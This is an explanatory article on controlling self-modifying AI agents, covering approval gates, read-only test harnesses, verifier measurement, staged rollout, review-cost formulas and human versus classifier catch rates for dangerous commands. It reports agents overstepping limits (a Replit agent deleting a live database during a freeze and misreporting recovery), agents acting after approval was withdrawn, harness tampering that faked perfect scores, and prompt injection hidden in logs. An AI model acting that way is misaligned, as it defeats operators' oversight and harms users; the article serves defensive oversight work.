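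After the write, something other than the agent should confirm the result and log it. The UT Austin slides show why with a July 2025 incident in which an agent on the coding platform Replit erased a live database with records on about 1,200 executives and as many companies. The agent told its user that the data could not be restored, but a restore worked. A useful log entry therefore records who approved which hash and what the live system contained afterwards, read directly from that system.

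### Asking a model to wait, and making it wait

The Replit user had repeatedly told the agent that the code was frozen. But the agent still had working credentials for the live database, and the software did not restrict their use during the freeze.

Santos-Grueiro measured how well such instructions work. Five models carried out tasks such as updating a support ticket. The system prompt allowed a change only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions. In some runs the agent received no signal, in others it received a notice, and in others it had a tool for checking the current status. The table gives the number of runs in which the agent completed the change anyway.

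| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

(Claude Fable 5 has fewer runs because its provider's safety filter refused some of the requests.)

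The three stronger models nearly always obeyed when told about the change, but they rarely looked for it themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol used the status tool in 34 of its 36 runs, but Sonnet used it in only 12. The first column is a little unfair to the models, because in most of those runs they could not have discovered the change. In 14 of the 36, however, their ordinary tools would have revealed it, and GPT-5.6 Sol still went ahead in eight and Sonnet in nine.

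When the service itself checked the approval as it made each change, no unauthorised change went through. The design guaranteed this, since the service and the scoring used the same rule. The more informative result is that the service refused no legitimate changes. In a related test, agents fixed a software bug and tried to publish the fix after the owner had silently withdrawn permission. Without a permission check, the three stronger models published in all 12 runs. With the check, they published in none, and in 11 of the 12 they went on to use a staging site they had separate permission to use, as their instructions suggested. An agent can therefore continue working after an enforced refusal if the operator has given it a permitted alternative.

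An approval gate can take very little code. In Cloudflare's system, a developer marks a tool with the setting `requiresApproval: true`. When the agent calls that tool, the software records the exact call and its arguments and stops before the tool runs. The prompt can still explain the rule to prevent wasted attempts, but the software enforces it even if the model doesn't follow it.

### Keeping the gate out of the agent's reach

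An approval gate fails if the agent can edit it. An optimiser can raise a test score by improving the agent or by changing the test, and changing the test may well be easier.

*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) looked for such changes in published records from five research systems that rewrite their own harness. In one large, mostly harmless edit, two lines replaced the measured accuracy with a perfect score before saving the result. The share of iterations with at least one finding ranged from 18.3% in AFlow to 84.6% in ADAS. Some ancestors of the best-scoring agent also contained tampering, which later versions inherited.

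Some of these findings will be false alarms, because a language model did the auditing and classified about 90% of edits correctly in a test with planted examples. Wang and colleagues also define tampering broadly enough to include incomplete records and results credited to the wrong version, and they make no claim about intent. Even so, the findings are common enough that an operator should not accept a score the agent could have altered.

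The usual remedy is to keep the tests and records somewhere the agent cannot write. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, recommend locking grading scripts and logs in read-only storage outside the agent's sandbox. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent that edits its own harness. That system keeps the scoring programs and hidden test data outside the sandbox so that the agent cannot read them either, because an optimiser that can read a test can write a prompt to fit it. The system also holds back any self-modification with a suspiciously large gain until someone has reviewed it. Outside its autonomous mode, a new test written by an agent has no effect until a person approves it.

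Even with these precautions, two of the operator's verifiers in *Infinity Machine* had flaws that agents could exploit for a full iteration before anyone fixed them.

Formal proof has the same weakness. *L3M* (2026) describes an agent system whose safety guarantees are theorems that a computer checks every time the software is built. A change that breaks a theorem will not build, but one that rewrites the theorem to guarantee less will, so someone other than the optimiser has to control the theorem statements. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) likewise puts every safeguard in parts the agent cannot modify, but still advises people to review the evolved code before using it.

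For the airline, the protected set would include the test conversations, the pass mark, the list of approvers, the logs and the switch that turns the gate on. The switch is easy to overlook. In Hermes Agent, the gate for skill edits is an ordinary setting, so an agent that can change its own settings could turn the gate off without editing any skills.

### A reference architecture for Kubernetes

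In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, Podala Narasimha (2026) combines most of these steps into one design for agents that manage Kubernetes clusters, which are groups of servers on which companies run their applications. Podala Narasimha assumes that an attacker already has full control of the agent, perhaps through instructions hidden in a log file that the agent reads, so every safeguard must work without relying on the model.

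The agent has no network route to the interface that controls the cluster, so its requests go to a gateway. The gateway checks the arguments of each request as well as the tool being called, because changing the number of running copies of a service is routine, but changing it to zero shuts the service down. How much the agent may do on its own depends on the kind of action and where it takes place.

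| Kind of action | Development | Staging (final testing) | Production (live) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe: read logs and settings | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose: draft a change or do a dry run | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person reviews and merges the draft |
| Act: change something directly | Automatic | Notify a person | Approval |
| Destroy: delete something | Approval | Approval | Denied |

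Suppose an alert reports errors in a live checkout service. One agent, which can read but not change anything, summarises the logs for a second agent, which proposes a restart. The gateway suspends the call and shows an on-call engineer the requester, the reason, the exact arguments and a dry run of the effect. The engineer's approval is tied to a hash of the tool and its arguments, and it expires. Once the cluster has checked the request against its own rules, a tool server with its own credentials performs the restart. A single log links the alert, the approval and the restart.

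The cluster's own check deliberately duplicates part of the gateway's. If an attacker's hidden text led the agent to try to scale the checkout service to zero, the gateway should block the request. If someone had misconfigured the gateway and it let the request through, the cluster would block it.

Some of the design applies directly to self-modification. One sample rule bars agents from changing the part of the cluster where they run, so an agent could not redeploy itself with different settings. The gateway also keeps a hash of every tool's description and quarantines any tool whose description changes. Material from untrusted sources needs review before it enters long-term memory.

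Podala Narasimha reports no measurements, so nobody knows how many attacks the design would stop or how much it would slow an operations team. A permitted action can still be a bad one, and the paper acknowledges that frequent requests could wear approvers out. It also lists inconsistency between the many policies as a remaining risk, and its own samples contain an example. The table lets an agent delete things in development with approval, but the sample cluster rule stops agents from deleting any application, even in development. That error makes the rule too strict, but one that made a rule too permissive would be just as easy to make.

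### Experts in charge at AskALCF

AskALCF answers questions from people who use the supercomputers at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. In *AskALCF*, Jiang, Keceli and colleagues (2026) added a pipeline that examines its answers, works out why the bad ones failed and drafts repairs. If a documentation page is missing, for example, the problem goes to the documentation writers, and if a search failed, it goes to the people who run the search system.

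The pipeline can draft a new page, but its service account has no permission to merge one. The documentation's designated owners must approve each change before it can reach the live assistant. Support staff also review every drafted ticket reply before it is sent.

Experts also control changes to the pipeline's own rules and prompts. For each proposed change, they name in advance which cases should improve and which should stay the same. They accepted three of twelve proposed changes and rejected nine. With those three changes, the pipeline's diagnoses matched the experts' on 123 of 150 cases, up from 108. On the 52 cases set aside for evaluation, matches rose from 35 to 40.

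So many proposals are rejected partly because test results can vary even without a meaningful change. Jiang and colleagues edited a prompt without altering its meaning and ran the edited version twice. The diagnosis changed in 9 of 171 cases the first time and 11 the second, and only two cases changed both times. If nine cases improved after a substantive edit, a reviewer could not tell from that number alone whether the edit had any effect.

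A trial of a prompt repair shows how this noise can make a change look better than it is. The assistant was asking too many clarifying questions. With one of the two models, it asked 145 times in 288 test questions, and 101 times after the prompt was repaired. But rerunning the old prompt gave 128, so the repair accounts for about 27 of the 44 fewer questions. With the repaired prompt, cases in which the assistant should have asked but did not also rose, from 4 to 9 with that model and from 17 to 24 with the other. Jiang and colleagues left the experts to judge whether this trade-off suited users' needs.

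By November 2026, no generated change had passed the final stage of this gate, in which the documentation's owners approve changes for the live system. All the measured gains therefore come from tests outside that system.

### Staged release

A staged release limits how much harm an approved change can do. The airline can also use it to detect harm if there are enough conversations to compare under the old and new prompts.

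Suppose the agent completes 50% of its tasks, and the airline wants to notice if a new prompt lowers that to 47%. A standard approximation for the number of tasks needed in each group is

n = 16p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the success rate and d is the size of the fall. The term p(1 − p) measures how much single pass-or-fail results vary. The 16 is a rounded value of 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². The 2 is there because both groups are subject to chance, the 1.96 allows a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. With p = 0.5 and d = 0.03, n is 4 / 0.0009, or about 4,400 tasks per group.

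| Fall from a 50% success rate | Tasks needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 400 |
| 5 points | 1,600 |
| 3 points | 4,400 |
| 1 point | 40,000 |

An airline with 1,000 suitable conversations a day, split evenly between the groups, would have a result in about nine days. With 100 a day it would need three months, and by then a weekly improvement loop would have proposed a dozen more edits. Testing an agent that already succeeds 90% of the time takes fewer tasks, about 1,600 per group to detect the same three-point fall, because its results vary less.

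An even split also exposes half of all passengers to the new prompt. If only 5% of conversations get it, the new group needs about 2,340 conversations, fewer than before because the comparison group is so large. But collecting them takes about 47,000 conversations overall, or nearly seven weeks at 1,000 a day. With a smaller share, a bad change reaches fewer people each day but stays in service longer before anyone can tell it is bad.

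In a small deployment, staged release can catch only large failures. With 200 tasks in each group, the airline could reliably detect a fall of about 14 points. It would catch a prompt that broke the cancellation process, but would probably miss a three-point loss like the one Anthropic measured after limiting the length of Claude Code's answers. Rare harms are even harder to detect. If 300 conversations pass without a privacy breach, the true rate could still be as high as one in 100.

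Small operators can detect a fall in performance with fewer tests by running the old and new prompts on the same saved tasks, so that differences in task difficulty don't affect the comparison. How many fewer depends on how often results change by chance. In one of the AskALCF tests, 14.4% of results changed when the unchanged system ran again. At that level of chance variation, and if the edit added little to it, detecting a three-point fall would take about 1,300 saved tasks, each run under both prompts, compared with nearly 9,000 live conversations. Saved tasks can't show how passengers will react to the new wording, so a short staged release is still useful for catching gross failures, with the earlier prompt ready to restore.

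## Deciding which changes need a person's approval

*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an agent writes new rules for itself and a program outside the agent decides which ones to keep. In 16 test runs, agents proposed 2,306 rules, an average of 144 per run, which is more than most operators could have a person read.

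### A test for side effects

The harness surrounds an ordinary agent and scores each turn of its work. If the scores stall or fall and a second check confirms a failure, the harness posts a notice, and the agent reads it and writes a rule to prevent the failure from recurring. The rule can take effect provisionally while the harness tests it, but it becomes permanent only if it passes. At an airline, some passengers might therefore encounter a new rule before the harness had finished testing it.

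To test a rule, the harness reruns up to three past sessions with the same kind of failure and up to two "protected" sessions, which scored well on at least one measure. Scores run from 0 to 1 and cover such things as task completion and correct use of tools. Let Δ_j(s) be the change in the score on measure j when session s runs again with the new rule, and let t be the measure the rule should improve. The harness keeps the rule only if

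Δ_t(s) ≥ 0.05 for at least one failed session s, and

Δ_j(s) > −0.05 for every replayed session s and every measure j.

The rule must raise the target score by at least 0.05 in one of the failed sessions, and no score in any replayed session may fall by 0.05 or more, however large the gain elsewhere. The airline's new line, "confirm before any cancellation", would have to improve a conversation in which the agent cancelled without asking. It would fail if it also lowered a score by 0.05 or more in a replayed conversation with a stranded passenger who needed a quick cancellation.

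Based on replay, the harness accepted 420 rules and rejected 383. Of the rejected rules, 211 (55%) had fixed their target but damaged something that worked, in one case lowering a task-completion score by 0.60. The other 172 had not fixed their target. About a third of the rules that fixed their target therefore did visible damage elsewhere. A gate that checked only for improvement on the original failure would have accepted all 211.

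The true share could be higher, because the harness replays at most five sessions. If a rule damaged one session in ten, five sessions picked at random would include a damaged one only 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). Some of the 211 rules may also have been harmless, because of random variation like that in the AskALCF tests. Tayebati and colleagues did not measure how often a second replay would give the same verdict.

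When replay is impossible, the harness checks whether the failure recurs in the next three sessions. This test has no protected sessions, so it cannot detect side effects. It rejected no rules on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks where the harness could never use replay.

Tayebati and colleagues also assume that the agent is not trying to get round their design. The agent cannot edit the gate or the stored sessions, but the design does not protect against an agent that saves instructions elsewhere, manipulates the scoring or writes a rule whose harm the scores do not measure.

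Rules that pass individually can still do harm together. In one run, the agent at first scored 0.017 higher than the same agent without the harness. By the last quarter of the tasks, it scored 0.016 lower, and its active rules had grown from 13 to 70. The harness also replays stored cases under all the active rules, but the decline was too small and too widely spread for that check to detect. A person approving one rule at a time would probably have missed it too.

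Average task scores were higher with the harness in all 16 comparisons, but only two differences were statistically clear. Tayebati and colleagues did not test an agent that kept every rule it wrote, so they cannot say how much of the gain came from the gate. The harness cost 1.7 times as much to run as the agent alone and took 1.7 to 7 times as long.

### A rule for unattended changes

The harness has no human reviewer. Wang and Qi propose a rule for when that is acceptable, based on two properties of a change, its recoverability and the strength of the verifier that checks it. A change may go live without a person's approval only if

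g = 0 and σ ≥ σ_min.

Here g is 0 if the operator can undo the change by restoring a stored version, and 1 if someone has to create a replacement and get it approved. Verifier strength, σ, measures how well the verifier agrees with a trusted reference, and σ_min is the lowest strength the operator will accept. If any of these quantities is unmeasured, the platform does not release the change and records what is missing, so a person can see what is waiting and why.

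A change has to meet both conditions because they protect against different failures. Even a strong verifier sometimes approves a bad change. If the old version is gone, any replacement has to pass the same verifier that approved the bad change. Keeping the old version makes the mistake easy to reverse, but with a weak verifier the loop would keep putting bad changes into service and taking them out again.

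On their own platform, Wang and Qi apply the rule as follows.

| Change | Old version kept? | Verifier | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt, tool definitions or skills | Yes | Measured and strong enough | The platform |
| Weights, with the earlier adapter kept | Yes | A model acting as judge, which can fail unnoticed | A person |
| Weights, with no earlier copy | No | Any | A person |
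| Any change | Yes or no | Weak or unmeasured | A person |

They tested the rule from start to finish only for prompt edits. The decisions about tools, skills and weights follow from the definitions.

Each operator also has to choose σ_min. Wang and Qi suggest first deciding how much performance loss from picking a worse change is acceptable, then testing verifiers of different strengths to find the weakest one that reliably stays within that limit. They give no general figure because their results were unstable. When they gave each candidate 15, 30 or 60 runs, the strength below which bad choices began to reduce performance came out at 0.49, 0.56 and 0.41 respectively.

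### Measuring the verifier

Wang and Qi tested one verifier, a language model acting as judge, on 80 simulated airline conversations. They compared its verdicts with those of a program that checked whether the booking database ended in the correct state and, in the few cases where it mattered, whether the agent had told the customer the required information.

| | Reference: success | Reference: failure |
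|---|---|---|
| Judge passed it | 30 | 4 |
| Judge failed it | 8 | 38 |

The judge agreed with the reference on 68 of the 80 conversations, or 85%. But simple agreement can be misleading, because if an agent succeeds 90% of the time, a verifier that approves everything will agree with the reference 90% of the time.

Wang and Qi therefore use the Matthews correlation, which takes account of all four cells of the table. With TP for true passes, TN for true fails, FP for false passes and FN for false fails, it is

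σ = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

The numerator is large when correct verdicts outnumber wrong ones in both directions, and the denominator scales the result to lie between −1 and 1. For the airline judge,

σ = (30 × 38 − 4 × 8) / √(34 × 38 × 42 × 46) = 1,108 / 1,580 ≈ 0.70.

Perfect agreement gives 1. For a verifier that always gives the same verdict, the formula gives 0/0, which by convention counts as 0.

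The figure of 0.70 is less certain than it would be if the 80 conversations had covered 80 different tasks. They covered only 20, each run four times, and all four false passes were on the same task. Allowing for the repeated runs, the 95% confidence interval is 0.36 to 1.00.

Two verifiers of similar strength can also make different kinds of mistakes. A program that compared the agent's actions with an expected list scored 0.67, close to the judge, but it passed 21% of the failed conversations, while the judge passed 10%. False passes let bad changes through, so Wang and Qi suggest setting a separate limit on them. To show that a verifier passes no more than 5% of failures, an operator would need to test it on about 59 different failed tasks without a single false pass.

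Some verifiers do not check what their operators think they check. Wang and Qi's platform used a judge to score training data for diversity, from 0 to 1, before fine-tuning a model. The judge's instructions were to reward examples from many source tasks and penalise sets dominated by a few. With three source tasks, it returned exactly 0.250 in all 40 runs, whether the most common task supplied a third of the examples or 83% of them. It returned the same score when the researchers removed every mention of imbalance from its instructions. The platform reported no error, and its operators had assumed the judge worked because it always produced a score.

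The fault depended on the judge model and the data. Two larger judge models responded to the imbalance in the same data. With six source tasks, even the faulty judge's average score fell from 0.94 to 0.37 as the imbalance grew, so a test using only that setting would have missed the fault. The score failed to respond to imbalance in nine of 37 combinations of judge, instructions and data.

An operator can catch this problem by removing the property that the judge should be scoring and checking whether the scores change. Wang and Qi needed 40 calls to the judge for this test. They repaired the fault by giving the judge a numerical rule to score the data no higher than 0.10 if one task supplies more than half of the examples. The judge followed the rule in all 30 runs, but with the original wording it had never scored such data that low. Because a new model or a reworded instruction could bring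 the fault back, they treat any measurement made before such a change as missing.

A verifier that works well on the current agent may misjudge an edited one, for example if the edit makes answers sound more confident. Lonkar (2026) simulated this problem in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*. Harmful changes lowered the true score by 0.10, but the evaluator overstated the effect of every change by 0.25, so a harmful change looked like a gain of 0.15. A gate that trusted the evaluator accepted at least one harmful change in 2,997 of 3,000 campaigns, while a gate that re-estimated the evaluator's error for each change accepted no harmful changes.

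That protection needs a lot of data. When the evaluator was unbiased, the careful gate accepted only 53% of the good changes, even with 5,000 test cases and another 5,000 calibration cases for each change and measure. Few operators could collect that many cases for every prompt edit, and the Self-Healing Harness used at most five. Small tests can still catch large faults, but they cannot support the kind of statistical guarantee Lonkar seeks.

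The direct evidence that weaker verifiers choose worse changes is thin, even though the effect seems obvious. Wang and Qi used verifiers of different strengths to choose among eight versions of an airline agent. A verifier with a strength of about zero chose versions whose task completion rate was, on average, 6.7 percentage points lower than that of the version a perfect verifier chose. With only 20 test tasks, the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.23), and a similar experiment with a retail agent showed no trend. The versions were also so alike that choosing at random would have lowered the completion rate only slightly. Confirming the effect would take about 220 tasks. Until someone runs that test, an operator has good reason to reject a verifier that gives no information, but little basis for choosing between a minimum strength of 0.5 and one of 0.7.

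### What a stored copy restores

The evidence for keeping the old version is stronger. Wang and Qi ran an unchanged agent twice and found that 95% of tasks had the same outcome both times. When they edited the prompt and then restored the saved copy, the outcomes again matched the original agent's on 95% of tasks, so the restored agent differed from the original no more than two runs of the original differed from each other.

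They then hid the old prompt and asked the optimiser to undo the change. Its three attempts matched the original agent's outcomes on 75%, 83% and 90% of tasks, compared with 98% for the unchanged agent on the same tasks. The average shortfall was about 16 percentage points. The gate refused all three attempts, so these results show what would have happened if one had gone live. The attempts were also close rewrites of one another, and a better optimiser might match the original more closely.

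Even restoring the previous version exactly does not undo what happened while the change was live. Wang and Qi ran three accepted prompt edits on 50 tasks and found that about 17% of outcomes changed, in addition to the 8% that changed by chance. Across the three edits, 20 task outcomes went from success to failure and 18 went the other way, so the average score barely moved. An airline tracking only its overall success rate would have seen almost no sign that individual passengers were getting different results.

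### What the rule lets through

On Wang and Qi's platform, edits to prompts, tools and skills can go live without a person's approval. Das and colleagues found safety failures after edits to the same parts, in 38.75% of tests for controller files and 55.8% for tools and skills. Either the platform's rule is too permissive, or the two sets of results measure different things.

There is a reasonable case for the rule. SEABENCH had no approval gate, and Das and colleagues deliberately searched for failures, so their results do not show how many of the edits Wang and Qi's gate would have stopped. The rule also doesn't require a particular reference, so an operator could choose one that includes privacy and permission checks. The platform would then hold back every edit until it had a verifier that agreed with that reference.

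Sending every edit to a person may make review less reliable. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that people who must approve a large volume of actions stop checking properly, and that auditing a sample of automatic actions with clear limits would catch more errors. The paper presents this as a hypothesis and describes how to test it, but reports no experiment.

The case against the rule is that Wang and Qi's reference checks almost nothing but the final state of the booking database. If a passenger wants to cancel and the agent cancels without asking for confirmation, the database ends in the same state as if the agent had asked, so the check records a success. A verifier could therefore agree perfectly with this reference (σ = 1) and still approve an edit that taught the agent to skip confirmations whenever it guessed correctly.

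Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, measured how much such a check can miss. They took conversations that τ-bench, an earlier version of the benchmark Wang and Qi used, had scored as successes. They looked for six kinds of violation, including breaking the company's policy, misstating it to the customer, inventing data and falsely claiming to have done something. Between 27% and 78% of the successes contained at least one violation, depending on the model and the type of customer service.

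| Model, on airline tasks | Successes by the benchmark's score | Successes with no violation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 40% | 9% |

Cao and colleagues used a language model to find the violations, then checked all 131 flagged airline successes by hand and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them. Their strict definition counts ignoring a customer's question as much as breaking a refund rule, so the figures do not measure serious harm. But an airline would certainly want to know about several of the violations, such as Mistral Large 3 inventing flight details and making arithmetic errors in refunds.

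Keeping the old version doesn't solve this problem, because somebody has to notice the harm before restoring it. If an edit made the agent disclose more personal information while completing more bookings, the measurements would improve and nothing would prompt a rollback. Chen and colleagues likewise conclude from their survey that evidence of greater capability is not evidence of safety unless the evaluation also covers the relevant safety properties.

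Wang and Qi's conditions therefore look necessary but not sufficient. An operator also needs a reference that covers the harms a particular edit could cause. A test of task success may be enough for a change to the wording of a greeting. An edit that affects what the agent discloses, when it asks permission or what it can spend needs separate safety tests, a person's approval, or both. Lonkar proposes keeping such requirements separate from the performance score, so that an edit that fails a permission or data-access check cannot go live however well it performs.

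The rule also poorly matches what people are good at reviewing. It requires a person to approve weight updates, which people cannot read, but lets prompt edits through without approval, even though a person could read and question their wording. For a weight update, human approval can only mean that someone has examined the test results and accepted responsibility for the risk.

### Sorting changes by reversibility and impact

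Most practical schemes sort changes before anyone tests them. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a gate that first blocks anything on a list of forbidden actions, then approves anything on a list of low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. The lists depend on whether an action can be undone and how much damage it could do. People spend their time approving safe actions if the categories are too broad, and keeping the lists up to date takes a lot of work if the categories are too narrow.

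*Builder, Defender, Breaker* treats reversibility as the most important criterion, because an error does less harm if the change can be undone. It also considers the possible consequences, how quickly someone must act, whether an independent check exists and whether an attacker could influence the input. Attacker influence matters for agents that learn from customers. A lesson drawn from passengers' messages deserves more suspicion than one drawn from the airline's own fare rules, because a passenger could write a message to manipulate what the agent learns.

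In that scheme, a person must approve some changes regardless of how they score on the other criteria. These include changing the system's requirements or the limits on what it may do automatically, retraining or replacing a model, and disabling a control. An agent that could approve such changes itself could remove the approval requirement from all other changes.

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a working platform where coding agents help scientists run computing jobs. By default, an agent may edit files in the user's project folders without asking. It must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory, because a write there could change the agent's own permissions. It must also ask before submitting a job, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. However, the platform has an "autopilot" setting that lets the agent act without confirmation, so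 these protections depend on who can change that setting.

Applied to the airline, the criteria might give the following result.

| Proposed change | Can the airline undo it? | Possible harm | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the greeting | Yes | Low | Automatic after tests |
| Add "confirm before any cancellation" | Yes, but not the bookings lost meanwhile | Moderate | Automatic in a small share of conversations if safety tests pass, otherwise a person |
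| Add a skill that reads passport details | The skill, yes; a disclosure, no | High | A person |
| Let the agent issue refunds | The permission, yes; the refunds, not reliably | High | A person |
| Change the tests, the approvers or the gate's settings | Perhaps, if someone notices | Weakens every other check | Always a person |

Several rows have separate entries for the change and for its effects. An operator who checks only whether a stored copy exists will put too many changes in the automatic group.

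Someone still has to decide which group a change belongs to. In *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, Salfeld-Nebgen (2026) proposes requiring signed evidence from independent sources for high-risk actions. Before an agent could release software, for example, separate services would have to confirm that the tests had passed, two reviewers had approved the code and a security scan had found no serious flaws. But this protects only the actions that an organisation designates as high-risk, and Salfeld-Nebgen leaves that choice to the organisation. Lonkar adds that the operator should assign the risk group before seeing any test results, so that a good score cannot be used to justify calling a risky change minor.

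Sorting changes one at a time also misses harm that builds up. Ten edits that each lower service quality by two points lower it by 20 in total, even though each might look acceptable compared with the version just before it. Lonkar proposes comparing every edit with a fixed earlier version, and requiring a separate test before a newer version replaces it. Podala Narasimha suggests limiting how many changes an agent can make in a given period, and having a person take over after repeated failed repairs to the same thing. For a self-modifying agent, the growth of its rule collection from 13 to 70 would be a sensible trigger for the same kind of review.

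Kaptein and colleagues argue more generally that the useful question about human approval is when to ask for it and with what information. A person who sees only the latest edit cannot judge a problem caused by the combination of the last fifty edits.

### When a review is worth its cost

The choice between releasing a change and sending it to a person can be written as a comparison of costs. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives the simplest version, in which an agent should act alone only if its probability of being right is at least

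1 − (cost of asking a person / cost of an error).

If a review costs $40 and a bad edit costs $2,000, the threshold is 1 − 0.02, or 98%. This assumes that the reviewer is always right. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) also counts the expected cost of the reviewer's own mistakes. For a proposed edit, a simple version is that review is worthwhile if

q × c × H > R,

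where q is the probability that the edit is bad after passing the automatic checks, c is the share of bad edits that the reviewer catches, H is the harm a bad edit would do before someone undid it, and R is the full cost of a review, including delay and any good edits wrongly rejected.

In Wang and Qi's airline data, 4 of the 34 conversations that the judge passed, or about 12%, had actually failed. Suppose this conversation failure rate also held for edits, and that reviewers catch half of the bad ones. The other figures in this table are invented to illustrate the calculation, with R again at $40.

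| Edit | q | H | Expected saving from review | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cancellation rule, released to everyone | 12% | $2,000 | $120 | Review |
| The same rule, released to 5% of conversations | 12% | $100 | $6 | Release automatically |
| New skill that handles passport details | 1% | $50,000 | $250 | Review |

The second row assumes that the airline would detect a fault as quickly in the smaller group. In practice detection takes longer, so the harm would be somewhat more than $100. The third row shows why a low probability of failure is not enough to justify automatic release when the harm is large and permanent.

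This sum treats each edit separately, but a bad edit can also lead to further bad edits. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes this effect in a formula for the share of an agent's actions that should go ahead without review:

a* = (R − h) / (2βh).

Here h is the expected harm from one unreviewed action and β measures how strongly errors spread through other unreviewed actions. The formula applies when h is less than R and the result lies between 0 and 1. With h below R, reviewing nothing would be the cheapest policy if errors did not spread. In the book's example, errors do spread and h is a third of the cost of review. This gives a* = 0.78, so a person should still review about a fifth of the actions.

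If reviewers have time for only a fixed number of edits, they should review those with the largest expected savings, so the passport skill comes before the cancellation rule. Sending them more edits can also make each review worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who becomes less reliable as requests accumulate, so the best threshold for asking depends on how many requests they have already handled. If an overloaded reviewer caught only 10% of bad edits instead of half, the expected saving from reviewing the cancellation rule would fall from $120 to $24, less than the $40 cost of the review.

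## How well human reviewers catch bad changes

Whether a review is worth doing depends heavily on the share of bad changes the reviewer catches. The calculation for the airline's cancellation rule used an assumed share of 50%. In a large experiment, people deciding whether to approve an AI agent's commands caught 13.6% of the bad ones.

### One dangerous command in each of 1,053 sessions

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the experiment, which used 1,053 paid professional testers recruited through a research vendor. They did coding work with Claude Code in an environment built for the study, approving or refusing the agent's commands. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers knew that the study was evaluating them, but not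 which behaviour it measured. Approving the command did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (14%). Anthropic's automated classifier, a model that reads a proposed action and decides whether to block it, stopped 937 of the same commands (89%). The classifier alone stopped 800, the testers alone stopped 6, both stopped 137, and neither stopped the remaining 110.

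| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either check could block a command, the two together would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, or 89.6%, against 89.0% for the classifier alone. Having a person read every command would have added six catches from the 116 commands the classifier missed. The testers' overall catch rate predicts about 16, so some commands were presumably hard for both to detect. An operator who treated the two miss rates as independent and multiplied them would expect 9.5% of dangerous commands to get through, but 10.4% would have.

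The order of the checks matters much more than this small overlap. If the classifier referred suspicious commands to people instead of blocking them, and those people decided as these testers did, they would approve 800 of the 937 commands. A warning from the classifier would probably make them more careful, but the testers saw no warning, so the experiment didn't measure this effect.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested a similar arrangement. People without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. In one group, a model reviewed the assistant's 18 actions and referred ten of them to the user, including all seven that went beyond what the user had asked for. The prompts described each action neutrally, without a warning. Across the group's 44 people, those seven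 actions produced 308 requests, and users approved 142 of them (46%). An operator who wants the benefit of a good classifier should probably let its refusals stand unless someone overturns them in a separate, recorded decision.

In Anthropic's experiment, detection also fell as sessions went on. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but part of the fall could also come from a change in which testers were still being prompted. Testers who click quickly may reach a fiftieth prompt more often than careful ones, and Anthropic does not report how it chose when each dangerous command appeared.

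If a reviewer catches 13.6% of bad edits instead of half, the airline's expected saving from reviewing the cancellation rule drops from $120 to about $33, less than the $40 the review costs. Reviewing the skill that handles passport details would still save about $68.

There are good reasons not to apply the 13.6% directly to self-modification. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose, whereas a developer whose own database is at risk might read more carefully. The harm in a lasting edit is also harder to see than the harm in a command. A command that deletes a database is obviously dangerous, but the harm in an edit such as "confirm before any cancellation" depends on conversations that haven't happened yet. On the other hand, edits arrive less often than commands, and a reviewer can spend ten minutes on one without holding up a coding session.

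Anthropic also sells the product, and published the results while making the automated mode the default. Willison (2026) responded in a blog post with the same title as the announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. He accepts that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour, but points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of the company's claims about hidden instructions from attackers. Anthropic still advises people to personally review Claude's high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, and an edit to a live agent's permissions seems to be such a change.

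### How automatic approval works

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version of the classifier. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check. Edits to files inside the project folder do too, because the user can inspect them through version control. The classifier judges all other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside that folder.

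The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model reasons through the same material before making the final decision. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to get an action approved. It also doesn't see the output of the agent's tools, where an attacker's hidden instructions would usually be.

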